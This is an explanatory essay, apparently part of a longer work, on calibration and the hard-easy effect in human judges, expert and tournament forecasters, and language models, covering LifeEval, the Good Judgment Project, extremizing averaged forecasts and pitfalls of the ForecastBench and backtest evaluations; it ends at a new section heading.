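Overconfidence grows on hard questions partly because the confidence scale has limits. On a scale from 50% to 100%, people who are certain can only err downward when they report their confidence, and people who are guessing can only err upward. Random errors therefore push ratings toward the middle. Juslin and colleagues estimated from the calibration curve in their own data that these errors have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Errors of that size alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence on a test where people score 50%, and 6 points of underconfidence on one where everyone is right.

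Another part of the increase comes from using accuracy twice, once to measure difficulty and again to calculate overconfidence. Suppose four groups are all 75% confident and would all be 75% right in the long run. By luck, two score 80% and two score 70%. The two that scored 70% appear to have had a harder test and look 5 points overconfident, while the other two look 5 points underconfident. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the questions into two sets, one to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence.

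Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 sets of results from their own laboratory. Correcting for the ends of the scale alone lowered the slope from 0.63 to 0.41, correcting for the double use of accuracy alone lowered it to 0.42, and making both corrections lowered it to 0.20. They concluded that two-answer quizzes give little or no support to the idea that people process information in a biased way. They would accept such a bias only if overconfidence also appeared on easier tests, and they could not find any study in which people answered more than 75% of fairly sampled questions correctly and were still significantly overconfident.

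The corrected slope does not support so strong a conclusion. It was 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27 either way, so the true slope could be zero or nearly 0.5. The researchers warn that errors may build up when one correction is applied after another. They also distinguish measurement error from a more genuine effect, in which people's confidence responds too little to difficulty and would do so again if they repeated the test. Correcting the measurements would not remove that effect, but Juslin and colleagues doubt that it should be called a bias in how people process information.

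Their review covers only quizzes with two answer choices per question. They accept that people are more overconfident when giving ranges, but they attribute most of the difference to how random error interacts with that format. Three years earlier, Harvey's review of the wider literature concluded that some overconfidence remains even with properly sampled questions.

### Facts a judge does not know are missing

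Moore (2022) proposes in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* that people neglect the ways they could be wrong, which is a possible cause of the remaining overconfidence. When there are many such ways, it is hard to consider them all. Someone estimating the cost of a building may allow for bad weather and higher steel prices but not for an old cable under the site. Because they don't know about the cable, they can't lower their confidence to account for it.

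Overlooking ways to go wrong could also produce a hard-easy effect. If hard questions offer more ways to go wrong, people will overlook more of them and be more overconfident. But overlooking them can only make people overconfident, so the theory has trouble explaining why people are underconfident on easy tests. Random error and a moderate expectation of success explain both results more simply.

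Soll, Palley and colleagues conclude in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people are aware that they lack information but don't know how to account for this in the probabilities they give. Thinking about the missing information may therefore help. According to Michael and colleagues, a 2017 study found that people became less overconfident after doing so. We would not expect this if people's errors were only random noise in their reports, so neglecting missing information probably causes some of them.

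### Eleven models and a lifespan test

The next question is whether language models' confidence follows difficulty any better than people's does. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. On multiple-choice questions, the models stated a probability for every option, and the researchers took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. Overall, confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the results differed greatly between sets.

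The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. All except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were consistently underconfident on science questions and on reading passages from a college admission test, where they did very well. Overconfidence depended so much on the questions that a different mixture would have changed the 9-point average. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this average is partly a result of including sufficiently hard questions.

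Comparing question sets in this way is an imperfect way to test the effect of difficulty, because the sets also differ in subject and format. In one set, the models rated ready-made answers and gave them too much credence. The 52% "accuracy" for that set is the share of those answers that were true, so it doesn't measure how hard the models found the task.

LifeEval, the lifespan test, avoids these problems by changing only the difficulty. It has 808 questions. A model that learns only that a person is male, and must guess his age at death to within one year, should have little confidence in its guess. If it learns that he has already reached 80 and the guess may be off by 20 years, it should be nearly certain. The true probability for each guess comes from the government's life tables:

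Probability = Σ (chance of living to age i) × (chance of dying at age i)

The sum covers every age in the permitted range, using the chance of living to each age given the age the person has already reached. The same tables give the best possible guess for each question. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the chance that this guess is wrong.

On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, and their true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, and the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46, so the models went from 25 points of overconfidence to 12 points of underconfidence. Many of the models nearly always rounded their confidence to a multiple of five, but rounding moves a number by at most 2.5 points, which is too little to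 explain these gaps.

The models' guesses about age were good. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the five reasoning models' guesses and 52.8% for those of the six chat models. The models erred mostly in judging how likely their guesses were to be right.

| Model | Average confidence | True chance of being right | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
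| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |
| Average of six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.732 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.168 |

The slope is how many points overconfidence rises when a question becomes one point harder. A model whose confidence followed difficulty perfectly would have a slope of 0, and one that gave every question the same confidence would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 came very close to giving every question the same confidence, at about 80% whether it was almost sure to get the question wrong or almost sure to get it right. DeepSeek-R1's confidence followed difficulty almost perfectly. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance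 of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues compare the reasoning models' advantage to the benefit people get from reflecting on why they might be wrong, but they did not test that explanation.

The table also separates a general bias from the hard-easy effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller slope than Claude Sonnet 4, but it was 10 points overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 4 was 4 points underconfident on average and still showed a clear hard-easy effect. The chat models as a group had both a steep slope and 14 points of overconfidence. The reasoning models had almost no general bias on this test.

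LifeEval gives better evidence of a real hard-easy effect than most human quizzes. It has no trick questions, and because the researchers score each guess with a known probability, luck can't make a question look easier or harder than it is. Errors at the ends of the scale could still contribute to the apparent effect, since a rating that should be near 10% has more room to go up than down. The models may also have seen the life tables in training. That should have improved both their guesses and their confidence ratings, so the remaining errors are more surprising.

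The chat models' average slope of 0.73 is almost the same as the 0.72 that Juslin and colleagues found for people on chosen quiz questions, but the match is less meaningful than it looks because the two slopes were measured differently. The human figure compares whole quizzes on a scale that starts at 50%, and it includes the effects of luck and trick questions. The model figure compares single questions on a scale from 0% to 100%.

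### Models that respond less than people

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models from 2024 directly with human results. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B answered multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at three levels: high school, college, and a set written by experts who had a PhD or were working toward one. Like people, the models tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But their confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did, and Claude's and Llama's confidence changed little with their accuracy.

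In the published figures, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 61 points from college biology to expert chemistry, while its stated confidence probably fell by only 8 to 16. It got 95.7% of the biology questions right, with a calibration error of 4.0 points, so its confidence must have averaged between 92% and 100%. On the chemistry questions it got 35.0% right, with an error of 48.5 points. Its confidence there averaged about 84% if it was too high throughout, which is likely with so few right answers.

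Models' weaker sensitivity to difficulty is consistent with the finding that they share the human hard-easy effect, because weaker sensitivity makes the effect stronger. If people's confidence falls half as far as their accuracy and a model's falls a quarter as far, the model's overconfidence will grow faster as questions get harder. Xu and colleagues described how much confidence changes, and Michael and colleagues described how much overconfidence changes as a result. The chat models' steep slopes on LifeEval fit the flat confidence that Xu and colleagues saw.

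The reasoning models, however, had an average slope of 0.17 on LifeEval, well below what people usually show on quizzes, so "less sensitive than people" is not a safe description of models in general. Even for the older models the comparison is loose, because the people and the models answered different questions. The human data came from Moore and Healy, whose questions Xu and colleagues could not obtain.

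Xu and colleagues also tried to make confidence follow difficulty more closely. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without letting it answer them, and collected the answers separately. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 48.5 points to 16.1, and on expert physics, Claude's fell from 55.6 to 16.7. But Llama's error rose from 1.4 points to 17.1 on college biology, where it got 90% right.

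One would expect that mixed result if the method mainly lowers confidence. Lowering confidence helps on hard questions, where it was too high, and hurts on easy ones, where it was about right. Telling an overconfident person to take 20 points off their confidence in every answer would cause the same problem. Only GPT-4o's confidence clearly became more responsive to difficulty.

All the models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Many of the old questions will be easy for a stronger model, so it would look less overconfident on them, or even underconfident, even if its confidence followed difficulty no better than before. LifeEval has less of this problem, because a person's sex and minimum age don't determine exactly when that person will die. Its hardest questions will stay hard, so researchers can still compare the slope across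 generations of models.

### A pattern that almost any judge can show

The hard-easy effect is weak evidence that models think like people. Any judge whose confidence changes too little with difficulty will show it, whatever the reason. A program that printed "80%" beside every answer would look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones without judging anything. The careless judge in the earlier example shows the same pattern despite having perfect insight, so two judges can both show the effect while having almost nothing else in common.

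Michael and colleagues treat the parallel between people and models as a clue to what causes the effect. They point to two possible causes in both, noisy confidence and ignorance of what one is missing. The noise explanation fits the human and model results, and it doesn't require models to have copied anything from people. But it doesn't explain why confidence is much noisier in some models than in others, or the 14 points of general overconfidence among the chat models.

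Another of Xu and colleagues' results is harder to explain as noise. The models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy was about the same. Confidence also varied with the race, gender and age of the person a model was playing, and was lower for a woman, for example. If confidence were just a noisy signal of accuracy, it should not change with the role when accuracy stays the same. These differences look more like stereotypes the models learned from human writing.

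## Calibration of expert and tournament forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. Unlike most people in the quiz studies, they have a lot of practice in putting numbers on their confidence. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from offices all over the country. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot a quarter of these forecasts in three curves, each covering more than 16,800. The stated probabilities differed from how often it rained by an average of 3 percentage points for the period just after the forecast, and 5 points for the most distant period.

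Other studies of forecasters found larger errors. In 1951 eight professionals in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain across most of the scale, and forecasters in Seattle and Great Falls, Montana, later did the same over 7,188 assessments. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect that forecasters naturally hedge, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Allan Murphy told them that the Weather Bureau's forecasters did better because they had more experience with probabilities and were making real forecasts on the job. Some of the earlier results came from experiments, or from events that forecasters did not usually assign probabilities to.

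According to Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, American forecasters have issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965. The program was therefore only about two years old when the Bureau began collecting its data, so the forecasters may not have had long experience with it. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters could state reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

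### Bridge players, physicians and intelligence analysts

In contract bridge, one pair of players commits to winning a certain number of tricks, called the contract, and everyone knows a few minutes later whether they managed it. Keren (1987), in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, asked players how likely each contract was to succeed. Experts were almost perfectly calibrated, and amateurs were overconfident.

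In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated the design with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 predictions. Contracts that players thought had almost no chance succeeded about 40% of the time, and those they thought were certain or nearly so succeeded about 75% of the time. Paying for accuracy made no difference to calibration. At two of the tournaments, the researchers drew three participants at random and paid each 100 zloty (about €23), while at the other two, the three winners could get up to 200 zloty, depending on their Brier score.

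Wishful thinking does not explain the amateurs' errors either. The player who has to win the tricks wants the contract to succeed, and the opponents want it to fail, but the two sides' predictions were about the same on average.

Bridge players also get plenty of feedback, which makes the amateurs' overconfidence more surprising. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) reports similar overconfidence among competitive players who predicted their results for whole sessions before playing, even though they learned their actual results every time, knew how good they were compared with others, and remembered their past results without bias. Krawczyk and Wilamowski point out that players rarely state their chances explicitly, which may be why the feedback doesn't correct them. A player who never wrote down "80%" finds out that a contract failed, but not that two-fifths of such contracts fail when only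 a fifth should.

Physicians can be much less well calibrated. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of their 1981 paper, studied physicians assessing patients for possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. When the physicians were most confident, giving a probability of about 88%, fewer than one in five patients had the disease. Their estimates were far too high, but they still carried information about who was ill, because the physicians were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should change the probability.

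Physicians may overstate the chance of pneumonia out of caution, since missing a case can be worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. An inflated estimate need not lead to bad treatment if the physician also requires a higher estimate before acting, but it can mislead a colleague. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians had a cutoff above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia, and that these cutoffs varied widely between physicians.

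Canadian intelligence analysts made the opposite error, expressing more doubt than their record justified. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports against later events. The analysts were very good at separating what would happen from what would not. They were more underconfident on harder forecasts than on easier ones, the reverse of the hard-easy effect, and more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes infer that analysts try to be informative while avoiding overstatement.

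### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the 1980s until 2003, 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics gave him about 82,000 probabilities. Most were for questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. According to Nate Silver's summary in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not.

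Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points on average. They were overconfident by more than 20 points on long-term questions in their own field and by about 3 points on short-term questions outside it. The specialists were more confident than people forecasting outside their specialty, but no more accurate.

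Tetlock found that how the experts thought mattered more than what they knew. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. Hedgehogs explained events with a single theory and were impatient with exceptions, while foxes combined ideas from several sources and more readily admitted that they could be wrong. The foxes were more accurate and better calibrated, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own specialty. One possible explanation is that specialists with a strong theory use new facts mainly to support it. Extra information also raised the confidence of Oskamp's judges far more than their accuracy.

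### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, began a tournament between five university-based research groups. Each group had to recruit forecasters and turn their predictions into daily probabilities for hundreds of world events. The Good Judgment Project, which included Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

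The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Their median age was 35, 83% were men, and 26% had a PhD. They had to complete about two hours of tests and exercises before starting. Those who made at least 25 forecasts in a year received $150 or $250, regardless of accuracy. Most nevertheless spent several hours a week following the news and researching their questions.

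IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011. It wanted questions that clear rules could settle, usually within a year, and it avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters had to assign probabilities to all possible outcomes that added up to 100%, and could revise them until the question closed. The project calculated a Brier score for each day's forecast and posted the scores on leaderboards.

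Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. They took the highest probability in each forecast as the forecaster's confidence. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and 63.3% of their predictions were right, a gap of 2.1 points.

Much of that gap came from forecasts of complete certainty. People gave an outcome 100% in 7.8% of the forecasts, and those outcomes happened 84% of the time. If every forecast counts equally, these contribute about 1.2 of the 2.1 points (0.078 × 16). Some people may have rounded up from about 98%, but that would explain only a small part of the 16-point error. Outcomes given 95% happened more often than those given 100%, at 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts were especially unreliable soon after a question opened.

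In the second year, the project asked forecasters to place themselves in one of five equal groups by their expertise on each question, compared with others answering it. Their average rating should have been 3, but it was 2.44. In Moore and Healy's terms, they overestimated their chance of being right but placed themselves too low relative to others. Their ratings had little to do with how accurate or well calibrated they were.

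### The randomized comparison

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, and to receive training or not. The training was online, took up to an hour, and came before the first forecast. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, to average several opinions, to use statistical models where they could, and to watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. They also took a short quiz, stated their confidence in their answers, and saw how accurate they had been.

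Teams had about 15 members, who communicated only through a website. The project encouraged them to explain their forecasts and criticize one another's reasoning, but they did not have to agree on a number.

| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
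| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training reduced overconfidence mainly by lowering confidence, by about 1.5 points, although accuracy also rose slightly. Working in a team raised accuracy by about 2 points. Among people who worked alone, training reduced overconfidence by a statistically significant amount, but the difference in overconfidence between untrained individuals and untrained teams was not statistically significant.

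Moore and colleagues were surprised that the benefit of such brief training lasted the whole forecasting year, about nine months. They had also expected that working in groups might make people more confident in a shared opinion, as it often does. They suggest that these teams avoided this because their members were strangers whose only goal was accuracy, so they had little reason to hold back disagreement.

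Selecting the best forecasters also improved accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters into five teams of 12 for the second. On Brier's original scale, where lower scores are better and saying 50% on every yes-no question scores 0.5, these "superforecasters" averaged 0.25 in the first week after a question opened and 0.07 in the last. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26. If the top forecasters had just been lucky in the first year, they should have fallen back toward the average in the second, and they did not. Moore and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their analysis, so the project's good average calibration does not depend on them.

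### Why averaged forecasts are often too cautious

The project had to give IARPA a single probability for each question, so it combined its forecasters' probabilities. A plain average of many forecasts tends to be more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it is often too close to 50%, even when the individuals are slightly overconfident. Jonathan Baron and colleagues on the project explained why in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* (2014).

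The average of several forecasts can be too close to 50%, partly because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose two people have evidence that justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One states odds four times too high (76 to 1, or 98.7%) and the other states odds four times too low (4.75 to 1, or 82.6%). The first forecast is only 3.7 percentage points too high, while the second is 12.4 points too low, so their average is 90.7% instead of 95%.

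The other reason is that forecasters know different things. Imagine three people who start at 50% on whether a government will fall. One hears that a coalition partner is unhappy, another sees a bad poll, and the third learns that a minister is about to resign. Each piece of evidence alone justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, and each person correctly says 70%. If the pieces are independent, someone who knew all three would multiply the odds:

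(7 ÷ 3)³ = 343 ÷ 27, or about 12.7 to 1

That is a probability of 93%, but the average of the three forecasts is still 70%. Each forecaster was right to be cautious about what they did not know, but averaging keeps all of that caution even though the group knows more than any one of them.

To correct for this, forecasters' numbers can go through a formula that pushes the average p away from 50%:

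adjusted probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1, the average doesn't change. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, and with a = 3 it becomes 93%, the right answer in the example. An average of 30% moves just as far toward zero. Statisticians call this adjustment extremizing.

The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If all three had read the same article, 70% would have been the right answer for the group, and extremizing it to 93% would have made the group seriously overconfident. Forecasts from people who have shared their evidence in a team should therefore need less extremizing than forecasts from people who work alone. Estimating a also requires earlier questions with known answers.

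### What makes forecasters well calibrated

The Good Judgment Project differed from Tetlock's earlier study in many ways, and it tested the effects of only some of them. The evidence is strongest for training, which the project assigned at random. But even untrained people who worked alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points, compared with 12 for Tetlock's experts, so something other than training must explain most of the difference.

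Prompt feedback may help explain why these forecasters are well calibrated. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and tournament forecasters saw their scores change each time a question closed. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that feedback mattered, but their own data give this little support. In the first month of the tournament, people were 59.0% confident and 57.0% accurate, so they were already well calibrated when they had received hardly any scores. People with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. The paper reports in one place that calibration improved within a year and in another that the data show no such improvement.

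This does not rule out an effect of feedback. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiments, nearly all the benefit came after the first round, and learning that quick would not show up in a comparison of whole years. Feedback may also have helped forecasters retain what they learned in training, as Moore and colleagues suggest. But the bridge amateurs suggest that seeing outcomes is not enough by itself.

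Forecasters may also be more honest when they know they will be scored. A television commentator gains attention from a bold prediction and is seldom penalized if it is wrong, whereas a wrong forecast made at 100% gets the worst possible Brier score. Moore and colleagues call scoring against a clear standard "undoubtedly crucial", but their evidence does not support so strong a claim, because their study had no unscored group for comparison. In Warsaw, paying bridge players by their Brier scores did not help, but the sums were small and went to only a few people.

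Forecasters' incentives outside the study may matter more than the rewards researchers offer. Moore and colleagues note that intelligence analysts answer to politicians who look for someone to blame for failures, which could explain why the Canadian analysts were timid. On this view, the forecaster with the umbrella problem, the physician afraid of missing pneumonia and the commentator who wants to be invited back all shift their probabilities toward the error that would hurt them least. Calibration then depends partly on whether forecasters face equal penalties for both kinds of error.

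Self-selection probably played some part too. The volunteers were unusually educated and willing to spend hours on research for little pay. Age and education were weak predictors of performance among them, but that is weak evidence about people who would never have joined. The volunteers could also choose their questions, and on average they answered 65 of the 344. Anyone who worked alone and skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same condition, which gave people a reason to skip subjects they felt they knew little about.

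The questions may explain much of the difference. Tetlock's experts were only about 3 points overconfident on short-term questions outside their specialty, close to the tournament's figure, and most tournament questions closed within a year. Listing every outcome and making the probabilities add up to 100% also helps, because people can't raise one probability without lowering another. This constraint resembles the rival answer that reduced overconfidence in Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein's experiment.

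The untrained tournament forecasters got 61% right and were overconfident by 4.3 points. Moore and colleagues contrast their results with the average overconfidence of 9 points in the quiz studies reviewed by Juslin and colleagues, but that average comes from questions that researchers had picked. For randomly drawn questions, on tests where people got 65% right, overconfidence was 5 points, close to the forecasters' figure. The formats differ, since some tournament questions had up to five outcomes, but the comparison suggests that these forecasters were less exceptional before training than the 9-point average makes them look.

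Moore and colleagues also compare the tournament forecasters with meteorologists, whose next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The tournament forecasters averaged 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day. These scores are limited evidence of good calibration, because the Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are, and many questions become easy just before they close. The calibration curves are better evidence, but the half a million forecasts behind them cover only 344 questions, so they are not independent. A single surprising election could make thousands of them wrong at once.

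### Judgments that never get a clear answer

When an event isn't clearly defined in advance, the same forecasts can look well or poorly calibrated depending on the definition used to score them. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made about 6,000 rain forecasts, some for six-hour periods and some for 12-hour periods, and it was unclear whether they had meant to count a trace of less than a hundredth of an inch as rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the 12-hour forecasts were too low if traces counted and very well calibrated if they did not. The six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they did not.

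Most political and personal judgments are vaguer than tournament questions. Nobody can score a claim that a policy "could destabilize the region", or observe whether a war would have started without a particular assassination. Moore and colleagues concede that people seldom have to make forecasts that can be scored, and even more rarely get prompt, unambiguous feedback. Their results therefore show what people can do under favorable conditions, and Tetlock's results on long-range questions are probably a better guide to how people do without those conditions.

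In theory, too, people whose probabilities are consistent with one another should not always expect to be well calibrated. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), they should expect good calibration whenever they learn each outcome before judging the next event. Without that feedback, and for events they regard as interchangeable, they should expect it only if they also regard the events as independent.

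Suppose an analyst makes 20 predictions for the coming year, all of which will come true if a ceasefire holds and fail if it collapses. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it will hold, so she gives each prediction 70%. She will look badly calibrated whether all 20 come true or none do, even if 70% was a sensible judgment about the ceasefire. If she had known the first result before making the other 19 predictions, she would have given them different probabilities.

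A good record on questions with answers is thus only indirect evidence about someone's judgment on questions without them. It is better than no record, because it shows that the person can use the probability scale and resist claiming certainty. But in the training experiments, calibration learned on one task carried over to only some other tasks, and nobody can check whether it carries over to questions without answers.

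## Language models as forecasters of real events

A quiz can overstate a language model's ability, because the answers may have been in its training data. Questions about the future avoid this problem, since their answers did not exist when training ended. They also allow a comparison with human tournament forecasters, who answer the same kind of question. In July 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from models, superforecasters and members of the public on 200 questions for the ForecastBench test. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists the resulting Brier scores (lower is better): 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public, and 0.136 for the best model without access to human forecasts. By mid-2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the superforecasters on this test, but most of those systems consist of more than a single model answering a question.

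### Live tests and backtests

ForecastBench is a live test in which systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so no answers can leak, but the results take weeks or months. A backtest is faster because researchers ask a model to forecast as if it were a past date and can score the forecast immediately.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways backtests can give away answers. Suppose researchers in 2025 reuse a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so they can only score the question in 2025 if she has already died. A model that knows the year of the test can therefore infer that the answer is no. For similar reasons, at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another needed no real forecasting.

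Search engines can leak later information too, even when researchers restrict the dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A model's official training cutoff is also unreliable, because developers may train it on later data, such as people's ratings of its answers.

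Even a small leak of later news into a model's training data can greatly improve its score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Suppose that without the leak, a model would have given 40% to an event that then happened, for a Brier penalty of 0.36. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls to 0.09. Halving the error removes three-quarters of the penalty because the penalty is the square of the error.

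Researchers often check whether answers leaked into a model's training data by comparing its scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training data could not have contained the answers. Four of the five still scored significantly better on the earlier questions. Training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later periods, and this produces the same pattern as a leak. A sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak.

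In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) took more precautions in building FABench, a backtest of 287 yes-no questions, all asked as of July 1, 2026. Models can search about 20 million news pages that a crawler saved before that date. They can also search the live web, where another model screens out pages containing later information. The saved pages cannot leak such information, and searching them alone gave the models about four-fifths of the benefit of searching both sources, so leaks can explain little of that benefit. The questions are less well protected, because whoever wrote them could see the outcomes of some.

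Repeated questions and small samples affect live tests as well. ForecastBench asks for up to eight forecasts on some questions, and these are not independent. A single surprise can also affect the answers to questions about different events. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who thinks a presidential election is a toss-up but forecasts a win for one candidate and adjusts every other political forecast to match. This strategy fails badly half the time, but it is more likely to top a leaderboard than honest forecasting. Entering many systems also raises the chance of ranking first, since one of them may get lucky. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which some superforecasters raised this concern about the benchmark.

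### ForecastBench in 2026

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which combine many people's views into a single price or probability. A program generates the other half from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported a Brier score of 0.102 for a preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20, 0.017 worse than the superforecasters' score. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that the superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions. By August, a system from the company Cassi had passed them on those questions, according to figures from a reanalysis in *The Copier Line* by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026).

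| Date and type of question | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, all | 0.096 | 0.136 (without human forecasts) | 0.121 |
| January 2026, all | 0.085 | 0.102 (Grok 4.20 preview) | – |
| April 2026, market | 0.039 | 0.059 | – |
| August 2026, market | 0.060 | 0.055 (Cassi) | – |

Scores are comparable only within the same row. The superforecasters' score on market questions rose from 0.039 to 0.060 between April and August, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench subtracts the market price's error on each question from the forecaster's error, then adds the market's average error across all questions so far. That average rose over those months, which made everyone's score look worse.

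*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the superforecasters and several systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. This result does not prove that Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The superforecasters' median still ranked first overall that month, according to Lightning Rod, a company with a competing system.

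The human data in this comparison are old and fairly limited. They come from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been settled. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that newer AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. The comparison also favors the humans in one way, because it scores the group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's.

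### What seeing the market price is worth

On market questions, both people and models can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus used this to estimate how much the systems add to the price. The Forecasting Research Institute had run its own set of models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Converted to Brier scores, the typical results were:

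- 0.235 for models that did not see the price, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.
- 0.102 for models that saw the price.
- 0.085 for a forecaster who simply copied the price.

Most of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price, and they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the displayed price, and none was clearly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When tested separately, each beat the price by more than chance would easily explain. The superforecasters' raw Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day their forecasts were due.

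Some systems submit forecasts very close to the market price. They may have copied it, looked up a newer price, or reached the same view from the same news. Cassi's developers use the price deliberately. If their system's forecast differs greatly from the price, another model reviews the forecast and can change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the superforecasters' lead at the time.

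### Metaculus's contests with professionals

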